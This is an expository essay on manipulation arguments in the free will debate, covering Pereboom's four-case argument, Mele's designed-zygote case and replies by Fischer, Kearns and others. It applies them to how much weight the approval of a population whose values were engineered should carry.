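# Manipulation Arguments and the Approval of Designed Future Populations

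## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A manipulation argument is an argument about free will that compares a person whose character or choice somebody has engineered with a person shaped by genes, upbringing and chance. If the first person is not to blame for what he does, and no difference between the two bears on blame, then the second is not to blame either. Philosophers mostly use such arguments to attack the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier events fix all later ones. The same comparison bears on a more practical question. Technology may one day let people choose their successors' values, and they might choose values that make their successors like the world they find themselves in. The successors would then sincerely say that they approve of it, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give their approval.

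Imagine a society in which a council governs for life, officials assign everyone a trade at fifteen, and nobody votes. Nearly all its members, if asked, say they would change none of this. They give reasons, they listen to objections, and they are cheerful. Now imagine three populations living in this way. Engineers made the first, the designed population: before any of its members existed, the engineers chose values for them that would lead them to approve of the council and the trades. The second, the undesigned twin population, has the same society and, person for person, the same psychology, but nobody aimed at it; migration, climate, ancestry and a run of accidents produced it. The third, the rewritten population, consists of people who used to have other values, many of whom disliked the council. One night somebody replaced those values with the ones the other two populations hold.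 (The example is an illustration invented for this text, not a case from the literature.)

A visitor who talked to one person from each of the three populations would find no difference in what they now care about or how well they reason. Only their histories differ, and the puzzle is how much those histories can matter when the people they produced are the same.

### Determinism, responsibility, autonomy and approval

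Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. In a deterministic world, a person's deliberation still settles what she does, although earlier events settle how she deliberates. There is also still a difference between a free citizen and a prisoner. Even Robert Kane, a philosopher who believes that free will and determinism conflict, writes in *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem* that freedom from coercion, addiction and political oppression would be better than its opposite in a determined world.

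Compatibilism is the view that people can act freely and be morally responsible even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this. Some of them, called libertarians (unrelated to political libertarianism), hold that people do sometimes act freely and that determinism is therefore false; others conclude that nobody is responsible. Compatibilists need to explain what responsibility does require, and Cyr describes two popular accounts in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*. The first, which derives from Harry Frankfurt, requires a person to act on a desire that she also wants to have. A kleptomaniac who hates her urge to steal doesn't meet this condition when she steals. The second requires a person to be sensitive to reasons, which roughly means that she can recognise a reason to act differently and act on it. Someone whose actions are determined can meet either condition, and so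 can every member of the three populations.

Three further notions are easy to confuse. Responsibility means being an appropriate target of praise or blame for what one does. Autonomy means governing oneself by values that are, in the relevant sense, one's own. The authority of approval is the weight others should give to someone's endorsement of her own life or society, either as evidence that it is good or as consent to it.

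Suppose Ruth grew up in a closed farming settlement whose elders taught her from infancy to love its ways and hid all other ways of living from her. She cheats a neighbour over a horse because she wants the money, knowing that it is wrong. Most people would blame her for cheating but doubt that she governs herself in loving the settlement. Her brother left at twenty, lived in a city for ten years, compared it with the settlement and came home. His attachment is as much his own as anybody's, but the elders have been hiding the settlement's debts, so his assurance that it is a secure place to live is poor evidence. Ruth's praise is also poor evidence, because she has nothing to compare the settlement with. It hardly follows that an outsider may take her to the city against her will, since her approval can still have some of the force of consent.

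Philosophers in this debate distinguish the first two notions. De Marco and Cyr (2024) report in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that John Martin Fischer has argued that people's unease about manipulated agents is a response to a loss of autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. If Fischer is right, deciding whether designed people deserve blame does little to settle whether they govern themselves.

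### The manipulation argument

Cyr's short introduction uses the story of a student called Beth, which goes back to the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth has friends, hobbies and good grades. Her professor tries to persuade her to give up everything but study. When that fails, the professor has neuroscientists secretly alter her brain so that she cares more about school and less about the rest. She wakes up surprised that she wants to skip a camping trip. She weighs the reasons, stays home to work, and offends the friends who were expecting her. She also endorses her new desire, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Many people think her friends would not be right to blame her. Cyr treats it as clear that the professor wronged her, whether or not she deserves blame.

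The general argument has two premises:

1. The manipulated agent is not responsible for the action.
2. Ordinary agents in a deterministic world do not differ from the manipulated agent in any way that bears on responsibility.
3. So ordinary agents in a deterministic world are not responsible for their actions, and compatibilism is false.

The first premise rests mostly on intuition. The second rests on the idea that both kinds of choice result from things outside the chooser's control. Beth's choice results from the neuroscientists' work, and an ordinary determined choice results from the laws of nature and the state of the world before the chooser was born. The argument is valid, so a compatibilist has to reject a premise. A hard-line reply rejects the first and accepts that the manipulated agent is responsible. A soft-line reply rejects the second by pointing to a difference between manipulated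 agents and ordinary ones.

Which reply looks better depends largely on the case. Beth and Derk Pereboom's Professor Plum are both victims of mid-life manipulation. Somebody changed the values Beth already had, and neuroscientists induce a selfish train of reasoning in Plum at the press of a button. A soft-liner can say that these interventions bypassed the victims' capacities to assess their own values, which ordinary upbringing need not do. But Mele also describes a case of original design, in which a person's character is fixed before the person exists. A goddess designs Ernie as a single cell so that he will perform a certain act thirty years later. De Marco and Cyr point out that she finishes her work before Ernie is born, so he had no developed capacities for her to bypass. The rewritten population is in Beth's position and the designed population is in Ernie's, so a reply that distinguishes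 the rewritten people from the undesigned twins may not apply to the designed people.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that the weak point of manipulation arguments is the word "manipulation". It covers several features: another agent is present, she intends the result, she foresees it, and she interferes with her victim's reasoning. They argue that until we know which of these features lowers responsibility, we can't tell whether determinism shares it.

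The argument can also be used against a particular compatibilist theory rather than compatibilism as a whole. Some of the earliest manipulation cases, which De Marco and Cyr trace to Taylor in 1963 and Slote in 1980, were counterexamples of this kind. If Beth satisfies Frankfurt's condition and still is not responsible, then the condition is not enough for responsibility, and a compatibilist can respond by adding a requirement about the agent's history.

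A parallel argument about approval has the same shape:

1. The approval of the designed population does not count in favour of its society.
2. The undesigned twin population does not relevantly differ from the designed one.
3. So the approval of the undesigned twin population does not count either.

Nobody picks the causes of her own first values. If that is enough to cancel the twins' approval, it also threatens the approval of every contented population there has ever been. The argument does not depend on determinism, since its three lines would be the same however much chance the twins' history included. A compatibilist who has refuted the argument about responsibility has therefore not automatically refuted this one. The word "count" is also ambiguous, because approval might fail to count as evidence and still count as consent.

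### Where the comparison came from

Philosophers were arguing about populations designed by God well before manipulation arguments took their present form. Believers have long used the free will defence to explain human wickedness. It holds that a world with free creatures is better than a world of automata, and that God cannot give creatures freedom and also guarantee that they never misuse it. In the mid-1950s two philosophers attacked the second of these claims.

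One of them was Antony Flew (1954), who argued against the theologian as a compatibilist in *Divine Omnipotence and Human Freedom*, a paper that also appeared in a collection of 1955. In the passages that Plantinga quotes in *The Free Will Defence*, Flew holds that a person could have helped doing something if he would have been able to act otherwise had he chosen otherwise. This can be true even if causes made his actual choice certain. On this view, God could therefore, without contradiction, arrange the laws of nature so that everyone always freely chooses rightly. According to Bishop's (1993) summary of the method in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defence*, God need only select suitable laws and a suitable initial state for a deterministic world.

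The other attack came from J. L. Mackie, who argued in *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955) that if a man can freely choose the good on one occasion, it is logically possible for him to do so on every occasion. An omnipotent God could therefore have "made men such that they always freely choose the good". A believer might answer that freedom logically requires some wrong choices. Mackie replied that freedom would then have to mean randomness, choice that does not come from the chooser's character, and that it is hard to see why anybody would value that.

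Alvin Plantinga, defending the believers, answered Flew and Mackie differently. He let Flew keep his definition of "free", because the defence survives if God values "unfettered" actions, meaning actions that are free in Flew's sense and also causally undetermined. Against Mackie, he argued that it is possible that God creates free people and they always do right. But on Plantinga's incompatibilist understanding of freedom, God cannot bring it about that they freely always do right, because their actions would then no longer be up to them. A population that happens to be good might still look exactly like one that somebody made good.

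Flew's argument is the reverse of later manipulation arguments. Flew begins with compatibilism and infers that people designed to be good could be free. Manipulation arguments begin with the judgement that designed people are not free and infer that compatibilism is false. Both rely on the same link between design and determinism, and logic alone does not determine whether to start from compatibilism or from the judgement that designed people are not free.

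Meanwhile, novelists had given the role of designer to human administrators instead of God. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a world state grows people in bottles and sorts them into castes, from Alphas, who manage, to Epsilons, who do the drudgery. Technicians stunt the lower castes before birth, and recorded voices teach sleeping children to be glad of their caste. Huxley's castes closely resemble the designed population, except that the technicians damage the Epsilons' minds. Readers may be horrified by the damage rather than the design, so all three populations in the running example have the same sound powers of reasoning.

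No such damage is visible in *Walden Two*, the 1948 novel by the behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner. Its planners condition children from infancy to want what the community can provide, and its founder, Frazier, thinks it is the freest place on earth. He explains that the community keeps joy and love, which are productive, and avoids jealousy, for which it has no further use. In a speech quoted in Time's *Skinner's Utopia*, he says his one lifelong idea has been "the control of human behavior". In the episode that LibreTexts' *Walden Two* reprints, visitors ask a Mrs. Nash whether the children who stay home from an outing feel envious, and she does not understand the question. She was twelve when the community began, which Frazier says was rather late to undo her early training, but he counts her a success and "a good example of the Walden Two product". Mrs. Nash is nearer to the rewritten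 population than the children born there are, because they had no earlier values to undo.

Kane built a manipulation argument on Skinner's community. Its members can do and have whatever they choose, which gives them plenty of what Kane, in *Free Will: New Directions for an Ancient Problem*, calls surface freedoms, but they lack the deeper freedom of having a say in what they want. Kane calls their condition covert non-constraining control. In De Marco and Cyr's summary of the definition, which dates from books of 1985 and 1996, the controlled person does what he wants and intends, but a controller has arranged for him to want and intend only what the controller planned. The control is non-constraining because nobody forces him to act against his wishes, and covert because he does not know about it. Kane observes that people feel demeaned when they discover such control. The designed population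 fits the definition exactly only if we add that its members do not know about the control, because the engineers might have told them everything and given them values that made them grateful.

Skinner answered that the members of Walden Two lose nothing. In his view, everybody is a product of conditioning, including outsiders, and people think they create their own wills only because they cannot see most of what shaped them. Skinner accepts the second premise of the manipulation argument as readily as Kane does, but they disagree about whether the missing freedom is possible. Kane thinks it is, and he states a condition for it. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause or motive of it. If her character is enough to explain a choice, she must have helped to form that character by earlier choices, and some of those choices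 must have been undetermined to stop the regress.

Kane uses a designed population of his own to show that chance alone is not enough for free will. God creates a world with a good deal of real indeterminism but sets everyone's motives and purposes in advance. Golfers in this world sometimes miss putts and assassins sometimes hit the wrong man, so people can do otherwise than they do, but only by accident. Kane concludes that they lack free will because they can never will otherwise. His conclusion is somewhat persuasive even to a reader who does not see determinism as a threat to free will, because someone else has set these people's wills entirely.

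Kane argues that if the causation is of the same sort, it makes no difference to responsibility whether a purposeful agent started it, and that compatibilists who disagree need to explain why. Fischer (2000), in *The Significance of Free Will by Robert Kane*, agrees about the agent but denies that the causation is always of the same sort. He argues that when a neurologist works directly on someone's brain, the process that leads to action does not respond to reasons, and would not even if a natural accident had started it, whereas ordinary deterministic processes often do. This is a promising way to distinguish the neurologist's victim from the rest of us, but it cannot distinguish a designed population from an undesigned one whose members respond to the same reasons in the same way.

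## Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom thinks that nobody is responsible for anything in the "basic desert" sense, whether or not determinism is true. In this sense, which is the one that matters here, a wrongdoer deserves blame just because he knowingly did wrong, and not because blaming him will do some good. Pereboom's argument against compatibilism uses four stories in which Professor Plum kills a Ms. White for personal advantage. The first is the story with the button. In the last, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and Pereboom holds that no change from one story to the next makes him responsible.

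### The stories

Caruso (2014) reproduces all four from Pereboom's book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, published the same year.

In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain at any time using radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have done so if they had not pressed it.

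In Case 2, a team of neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly often, but not always. They intended that he would decide to kill in just these circumstances, and nobody interferes when he makes that decision.

In Case 3, Plum's community, rather than neuroscientists, trained him into the same habits of reasoning. The training ended before he was old enough to stop or change it.

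In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. He turns out exactly as selfish as the other Plums.

Pereboom stipulates that the brain processes behind Plum's reasoning and decision are the same in all four cases. Only their causes differ, as with the designed population and its undesigned twins.

He also makes Plum pass the tests that leading compatibilists had proposed. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, counts five of them:

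- Plum acts in character, since he is often selfish. This condition goes back to David Hume.
- No irresistible desire drives him, which Hume and A. J. Ayer required.
- He wants to be moved by the desire that does move him, as in Frankfurt's account.
- His deliberation responds to reasons. In some situations where his reasons were different, it would have led him to spare White. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed this test.
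- He can grasp moral reasons and govern his conduct by them, and he does so when the selfish reasons are weak. R. Jay Wallace is the source here.

### The argument

Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. If they are right, passing all five tests is not enough for responsibility.

The main change from Case 1 to Case 2 is that forty years, instead of a few seconds, pass between the scientists' work and the killing. Pereboom thinks it would be unprincipled to hold Plum responsible because of the longer delay. He challenges compatibilists to name a feature that makes Plum responsible in Case 3 but not in Case 2, and believes there is none. The obvious change from Case 3 to Case 4 is that other people no longer make Plum what he is. Pereboom addresses this with an extra case, in which a machine that came into existence by chance produces in Plum the same states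 that the neuroscientists produced. He judges that Plum is still not responsible, and infers that Plum's lack of responsibility never depended on the involvement of other people.

The argument then runs:

1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between neighbouring cases can explain, in a principled way, why he would be responsible in the later one but not in the earlier.
3. The best explanation of his lack of responsibility throughout is that factors beyond his control causally determine his decision.
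4. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else whose actions have causes of this kind.

Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, points out that lines 1 and 2 are enough to settle Case 4. If Plum is not responsible at the start and no step makes a difference, he is not responsible at the end, and compatibilism is false whatever the explanation. Mickelson (2017), in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, explains that without line 3 the argument shows at most that nobody in a deterministic world acts freely, not that determinism is the reason.

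That explanation is the part of the argument most open to objection. Mickelson describes a variant of Case 2 by Alfred Mele in which the program includes a tiny chance, every few seconds, of incapacitating Plum. It never does, and he kills White. His decision is no longer strictly determined, but it would be odd to say that this chance of incapacitation makes him responsible. Some philosophers conclude that the problem is constitutive luck, meaning luck in the traits that make someone the kind of person he is. Nobody creates himself from nothing, whether or not determinism is true, so if these philosophers are right, nobody could ever act freely. A compatibilist can use Mele's variant against line 3, but it gives compatibilism little support, because on this view the designed people, their twins and everyone else would be equally unlucky.

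Line 2 depends heavily on the case in which a machine replaces the neuroscientists. Some soft-liners hold that Plum is excused precisely because somebody intended the result. Matheson adds that if a reader excuses Plum only because other people controlled him, she loses her reason for excusing him when she learns that their control is irrelevant. Pereboom therefore needs readers to go on excusing Plum in the machine case, and it isn't enough for him to say that the neuroscientists merely make the problem vivid. Matheson thinks readers will still excuse Plum.

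### Where designed people fall on the scale

The designed population resembles Plum in Case 2, since its engineers also did all their work at the start. A culture that shapes its children, like Ruth's settlement or Walden Two, resembles Case 3, and the undesigned twins resemble Plum in Case 4. The order is useful because it shows that anyone who excuses designed people but blames people with a strict upbringing has to find a difference between programming and schooling. Both shape a child who can't object, and both may produce the same adult.

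The match is imperfect because Plum's programmers aimed at a murder, whereas the engineers aimed at contentment, and nobody does wrong simply by being contented. The four cases bear directly on whether designed people deserve blame for what they do to one another, for example when a designed official takes a bribe to give a boy a better trade. They bear only indirectly on the authority of that official's approval.

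The rewritten population fits none of the four cases. Case 1 comes closest, since it also involves interfering with an existing adult. But the button only briefly strengthens a selfishness that Plum already had, whereas the rewriting had replaced people's values by the next morning.

### How Case 1 changed

Pereboom first published the argument in a 1995 article, *Determinism al Dente*. Critics argued for years over the version in his 2001 book *Living Without Free Will*. In its Case 1, which is much more extreme than the one above, the neuroscientists have created Plum and control him by "directly producing his every state from moment to moment". They press a series of buttons, rather than the single button in the later version.

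Several critics objected that such a Plum is hardly an agent at all. Demetriou turned the objection into a dilemma. Pereboom describes the scientists as producing Plum's every state, but he also describes Plum as regulating his own behaviour. If Plum is in control, the scientists' involvement is no reason to excuse him. If the scientists are in control, each state of Plum's brain comes from them and not from the state before it. An ordinary man's thoughts cause his next thoughts, even in a deterministic world. Plum's thoughts would then follow one another only because the scientists put them in that order, so he wouldn't be reasoning, even though he might have the same experiences as the ordinary man.

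Demetriou thinks that Plum is still not producing his own thoughts even if the scientists happen to give him exactly the ones he would have had without their intervention, so long as they choose those thoughts for reasons of their own.

Pereboom responded with the 2014 version, in which the scientists now act only once, before the deliberation begins, and Plum then deliberates and acts himself. Pereboom compares the effect to hearing that the home team has lost, which can make a fan meaner for a while without taking away his agency.

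Matheson thinks that the argument was stronger with the more drastic manipulation and that this retreat is unnecessary, because manipulation can be drastic without destroying agency. The scientists could monitor Plum's brain and add only what his own states lack, much as a friend who has talked someone into a plan keeps badgering him to go through with it. Each of Plum's thoughts would then help cause the next, which answers the charge that his thoughts are causally idle. But it also makes the scientists more like the friend, and people seldom escape blame because a friend badgered them.

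### Fischer on ownership

Fischer, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, accepts the 2014 stories and tries to separate Case 1 from Case 2. He is not sure that Plum escapes responsibility even in Case 1, because a strong selfish urge need not be irresistible, but he grants for the sake of argument that Plum does. His objection to Kane's neurologist does not apply here, since Pereboom stipulates that Plum's reasoning responds to reasons. Fischer therefore turns to the other requirement of the theory he developed with Ravizza. On that theory, a responsible person acts from a mechanism, such as ordinary practical reasoning, that responds to reasons and is his own.

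A mechanism becomes someone's own when he takes responsibility for it, usually while growing up. To do so, he must see that his choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or resent him for how he exercises this power, and base this view of himself appropriately on the evidence.

Fischer argues that Plum has done all this in Case 2. The neuroscientists gave him his initial dispositions but did not intervene again, and he took responsibility for his own way of reasoning as everybody does, starting from endowments he did not choose. In Case 1 he took responsibility for his ordinary reasoning, but the scientists then secretly replaced it with a mechanism he never took responsibility for. Fischer calls Case 2 "initial design" rather than manipulation, and is inclined to say that Plum is responsible in it.

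In 2001, Pereboom objected that programmers could also make Plum take responsibility. Fischer replies that the requirement about evidence should exclude implanted beliefs, though he admits that this idea needs much more work. The problem is less serious than it looks for the designed population. Suppose a designed child breaks a neighbour's window, sees the neighbour's anger and learns that people hold her to account. Her evidence that she is a responsible agent is as good as any other child's, even if her engineers foresaw that she would learn this.

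Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, rejects the distinction, arguing that Plum owns his reasoning in Case 1 as much as in Case 2. Bad news makes people behave worse, and a disgusting smell makes them judge others more harshly, yet nobody supposes that these people are reasoning with a mechanism that isn't theirs. If a brief outside influence were enough to cancel ownership, people would hardly ever be responsible, and Fischer himself wants a theory on which responsibility is not so fragile.

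Pereboom assigns numbers to the push to show that it is resistible. In his example, making Plum decide to kill in these exact circumstances takes at least 15 "egoistic strength units". The units are expensive, so the scientists induce only 15. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, the decision would have taken 16 units, and White would have lived. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias had suggested that readers excuse Plum because they assume the scientists would raise the dose if he were kinder, whereas nothing in ordinary determinism would compensate in this way. Pereboom therefore adds that the scientists' equipment cannot produce more than 15 units.

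These repairs make Plum seem a little blameworthy, because the more the button's effect resembles a bad mood, the less obviously it excuses murder. Pereboom expects this reaction and responds by stressing again that the scientists correctly calculated what would guarantee the killing and then did it. He also grants that a compatibilist with the opposite intuition is not irrational. His point about ownership, if it succeeds, shows only that Cases 1 and 2 should be judged alike. Plum might be responsible in both, and Pereboom expects his answer to push Fischer towards that hard-line reply. Michael McKenna reaches the same reply by taking the cases in reverse, from the ordinary man to the button.

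### Deviant causes and masked abilities

Two recent papers try to distinguish Case 1 from Case 2 without relying on Fischer's notion of ownership. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that in Case 1 Plum does not even decide to kill White, although he ends up intending to.

The argument starts from a familiar difficulty about action, which is that a desire or intention can cause the matching result in the wrong way. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His desire caused the man's fall, but he did not drop him intentionally. In Christopher Peacocke's related example, a neurophysiologist reads off what someone intends to do and decides to produce the matching movements in that person's body. The movements fit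 the intention, but they are the neurophysiologist's doing. John Bishop called cases like Peacocke's "heteromesial", because the path from the intention to the result runs through somebody else's intentions.

Buckareff finds the same structure in Case 1. Plum forms his own intention to make up his mind about White. From then on the neuroscientists guide the process, because they fix how much weight he gives to his selfish reasons in order to get the result they want. To act intentionally, a person has to guide the process from intention to result himself. The scientists would still be guiding it if the button only made the killing more likely, so the point doesn't depend on determinism. The disappointed sports fan is different, because he responds to an event in his surroundings and nobody is using his disappointment to carry out a plan.

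This explains well why Case 1 is disturbing, but the explanation needs a second agent, or at least a device that carries out a second agent's plans. It is therefore hard to apply to Pereboom's undesigned machine, which carries out no one's plans. If Plum doesn't act intentionally when scientists alter his brain, it would be strange if he did when the machine makes the same alteration. But if he doesn't act intentionally in either case, something other than the scientists' intentions was the problem.

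In Case 2 nobody intervenes while Plum is deciding, so he seems to meet Buckareff's conditions for intentional action. Buckareff leaves open whether Plum acts freely, and has some sympathy for both soft-line and hard-line answers.

Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, makes the less drastic claim that in Case 1 Plum keeps his ability to decide on the basis of reasons, but the button masks it. The term comes from work on dispositions such as fragility, where a mask stops a disposition from showing itself without removing it. For example, a glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it won't break when someone drops it. People's abilities can be masked too. A paramedic in handcuffs still has the ability to save a dying man, but nobody should blame him for failing to save the man if he did not bring the handcuffs on himself.

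Plum does make a decision. Turyn compares him to a swimmer carried by a strong current along exactly the route she would have swum. She is able to swim it, but much of her movement comes from the current. Similarly, the button interferes with Plum's ability to choose while producing a result that looks like the normal exercise of that ability. An ability can be masked to different degrees, so Turyn allows that Plum may keep some of the blame.

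Turyn argues that determinism itself cannot be a mask. If the past and the laws of nature counted as one, they would mask a glass's fragility every time it fell and by luck did not break, and a talkative man's talkativeness every time he was quiet. Nobody thinks of fragility or talkativeness in that way. So the ordinary Plum of Case 4 exercises his abilities unmasked, even though his brain is in the same state as the manipulated Plum's.

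The sports fan is a harder case for Turyn than for Buckareff, since disappointment presumably masks the fan's better judgement and people blame him anyway. Turyn answers that either the fan could have foreseen his bad temper and taken precautions, as a drunk driver could have, or he is somewhat less to blame. The first answer works for football but not for an unexpected bad smell. The second seems right for a strong influence, but it risks slightly reducing the blame of anyone who is tired or hungry.

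Turyn is definite that Plum is responsible in Case 2, because the programmers made him just like any other agent and nothing interferes when he deliberates. Turyn adds that if someone described the programming so that it did act as a mask, the line would fall between Cases 2 and 3 instead.

That qualification matters because designed populations can be built in more than one way. Engineers might choose people's starting values and then leave them alone, which Demetriou calls "create and release". Or they might install something that damps down anger at the council whenever it arises. A citizen with such an implant may be capable of outrage but never able to show it, and on Turyn's view her calm would not be fully her own doing. The designed population in the running example was created the first way, so its members' abilities work as freely as their twins' do.

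The rewritten population is harder to classify. Once the rewriting is over, nobody is steering these people's deliberation and nothing masks their abilities, so neither Buckareff nor Turyn has an obvious reason to excuse what they do next. Fischer might say that they have not yet taken responsibility for their new way of reasoning, but after a few years they presumably will have. If the rewriting does lasting damage to responsibility, the explanation must lie in how they acquired their values, not in what happens when they act.

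### Starting again from Case 2

If Fischer or Turyn is right, Cases 1 and 2 differ in a way that matters for responsibility, and designed people are as responsible for their actions as their undesigned twins. Both may still not be responsible at all, since a difference between the first two Plums doesn't show that the ordinary Plum is responsible.

Pereboom can also drop Case 1 and begin with Case 2, which Mickelson reports he thinks can support the argument by itself. Demetriou concedes that her objection would not apply to a version in which the scientists make Plum and then release him, but she considers that a different argument and suspects that compatibilists can often answer such cases by holding the agent responsible. Turyn expects the shorter argument to be much weaker. People meet manipulators in real life and have some practice in judging their victims, but nobody has met a man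 whom scientists programmed at birth to commit a murder. Still, anyone who remains convinced that such a man is not to blame, without relying on the button in Case 1, can argue step by step from his case to ours.

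## Mele's designed zygote

The neuroscientists in Case 2 programmed Professor Plum when he was already alive. Alfred Mele's story of Diana and Ernie begins before Ernie exists.

### The story and the argument

Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes the story in full from Mele's book *Free Will and Luck* (2006). Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the present state of the universe to work out exactly what kind of zygote, or fertilised egg, would grow into a person who brings the event about. She then puts that zygote together inside a woman called Mary. Thirty years later, Mary's son Ernie considers what to do, judges that a particular act would be best and does it, bringing about the event.

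Mele does not say what Ernie's act is. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias use the example of someone who finds a wallet containing $100 on an empty street and steals it, and we can suppose that Ernie does the same.

Mele takes care to make Ernie a good candidate for responsibility. Ernie is mentally healthy and has excellent self-control. He deliberates reliably, and nobody has forced any of his relevant attitudes on him. If he has values that he could not give up, they play no part in the theft. An account that Mele had offered to compatibilists treats these conditions as enough for acting freely, and Kearns assumes that Ernie meets compatibilists' other conditions too. Mele soon adds that Diana planned everything else Ernie does. Otherwise a reader might excuse him for stealing the wallet but still hold him responsible for his other actions.

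Discussions of the case often include a second man, Bernie, whose parents conceived him in the usual way. He has the same constitution as Ernie, goes through the same reasoning and also steals a wallet. Bernie corresponds to a member of the undesigned twin population, and Ernie to that member's designed counterpart.

Mele's original argument runs:

1. Ernie is not free or responsible for anything, because of the way his zygote came about in his deterministic universe.
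2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between the origin of Ernie's zygote and that of any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism precludes freedom and responsibility.

To support line 2, Mele imagines another deterministic universe in which the same zygote forms in Mary in the normal way and Ernie lives exactly the same life. Ernie has no say in either universe about what produced the zygote, what the rest of the world was like at the time or what the laws of nature are, so it is hard to see why he would be freer in one than in the other. Mele sees no way to reject this premise, but points out that a compatibilist can accept it, because Ernie might be free in both universes.

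Line 1 rests on the reader's reaction to Ernie. Mele suggests that an incompatibilist might support it by comparing Ernie with a robot whose designers have programmed its responses. But he warns that the reaction is poor evidence if people have it only because they already think determinism rules out freedom. Mickelson (2015) reports in *The Zygote Argument is invalid* that Mele says he does not have the reaction himself. He is undecided about line 1 and therefore about the conclusion. Still, he calls the argument a large part of what keeps him from "coming down off the fence" and endorsing compatibilism. Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, sides with compatibilism, partly on the basis of a version in which ordinary parents take Diana's place.

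### A life made to fit

Ernie is the closest model in this literature for a member of the designed population. Beth, the student in Cyr's example, could complain that her professor took away things she cared about, but Ernie had no earlier concerns for Diana to override. Diana also didn't alter a child who would have existed anyway, since Ernie would not have existed if she hadn't made him. The engineers are in the same position, so anyone who thinks they damaged their people's freedom has to explain how without claiming that these people used to be freer.

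Diana controls more than the engineers do, because she plans every act of Ernie's life, while they choose only values. A designed official who takes a bribe may be doing something his engineers never considered.

Mele says that Diana doesn't manipulate Ernie, because one can manipulate only something that already exists. He therefore calls his argument an "original-design" argument. Kearns sees nothing wrong with the idea of manipulating a person before that person exists, but thinks the choice of word matters little and is happy to speak of programming or design instead. Mickelson considers Mele's usage too narrow, and thinks the story moves people because Diana appears to manipulate Ernie, whether or not she really does.

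Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, thinks the dispute is more than verbal. Diana does nothing after the zygote exists, yet Ernie's whole life goes as she planned. She can achieve this only by placing the zygote where the circumstances will keep suiting it for thirty years, so the two have to be "made for each other". Schlosser calls this indirect manipulation and argues that it makes Ernie relevantly different from ordinary people, and that premise 2 is therefore false.

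Schlosser's argument uses a man called Eduard, who has an ordinary origin and upbringing. Diana arranges a situation in which she knows that Eduard will make a promise and break it. He seems just as responsible as if he had met the same situation by chance, because it only brings out a character he already has. But suppose Diana also arranged every circumstance that formed his character in childhood or transformed it later, so that he would act as she wished. Schlosser's intuition is that Eduard would then not be free, and he thinks the same is true of Ernie.

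This describes the designed population well. A preference for being told one's trade at fifteen is convenient only where officials assign trades, and the engineers chose the preference with the officials in mind. But Bernie's zygote fits his surroundings as exactly as Ernie's does, or he would not have led the same life. The only difference is that someone arranged the fit in Ernie's case. Schlosser's objection therefore depends on whether that difference matters, and he relies mainly on his intuition about Eduard to show that it does.

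### Kearns's dilemma

According to premise 1, Ernie is unfree *because of the way* his zygote came about. Kearns asks which feature of its origin is supposed to make him unfree.

If Ernie is supposed to lack moral responsibility because of determinism alone, the premise that he lacks it will persuade only people who are already incompatibilists. If the reason is determinism combined with Diana's plan, then premise 2 is false, because Bernie is determined but nobody planned his life.

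That leaves Diana's plan by itself. To test this, Kearns gives Ernie the small chance of incapacitation that Mele gave Plum, so that Diana plans his life without determining it. The mishap never happens, and he does everything she planned. Kearns doubts that this Ernie is unfree. Even if he is, we can't infer anything about Bernie, since Mele defended premise 2 by pointing out that the past and the laws fix Ernie's life in both universes, which isn't true in Kearns's version.

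A defender of the argument might refuse to say what makes Ernie unfree and rely on the bare judgement that he is. Kearns replies that the judgement should then survive when the plan goes wrong, provided the universe is still deterministic. He offers four variants, in all of which Ernie is as sane and self-controlled as before:

- Diana miscalculates, and Ernie leads a life quite unlike the one she planned.
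- Diana makes him without planning or predicting anything he will do.
- Ernie carries out her plan, but only because he finds out that she made him and is immensely grateful.
- A slight mistake of Diana's lets Ernie discover the plan. He rebels and lives an entirely different life.

Kearns thinks only a committed incompatibilist would call Ernie unfree in these stories. He concludes that manipulation arguments in general face a dilemma. If the manipulation helps make the agent unfree, then ordinary agents are relevantly different. If it doesn't, then we should be able to remove it and still judge the agent unfree, which most of us can't do. Kearns does not need to decide whether the original Ernie is free, so his reply is neither hard-line nor soft-line.

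Kearns's variant, with the grateful Ernie, is especially relevant to a designed population whose members know their origin. If they support the council out of gratitude that nobody planned, the variant is a reason to think they support it freely. If the engineers planned the gratitude too, it is part of the design, and the variant doesn't help us judge whether their support is free.

Patrick Todd, who defends a modified version of Mele's argument, replies to Kearns in passages that Schlosser quotes. Todd accepts that Diana does not make Ernie unfree. In his view, she only helps us see that something else does, as a dye can reveal a crack in a metal casting without causing it.

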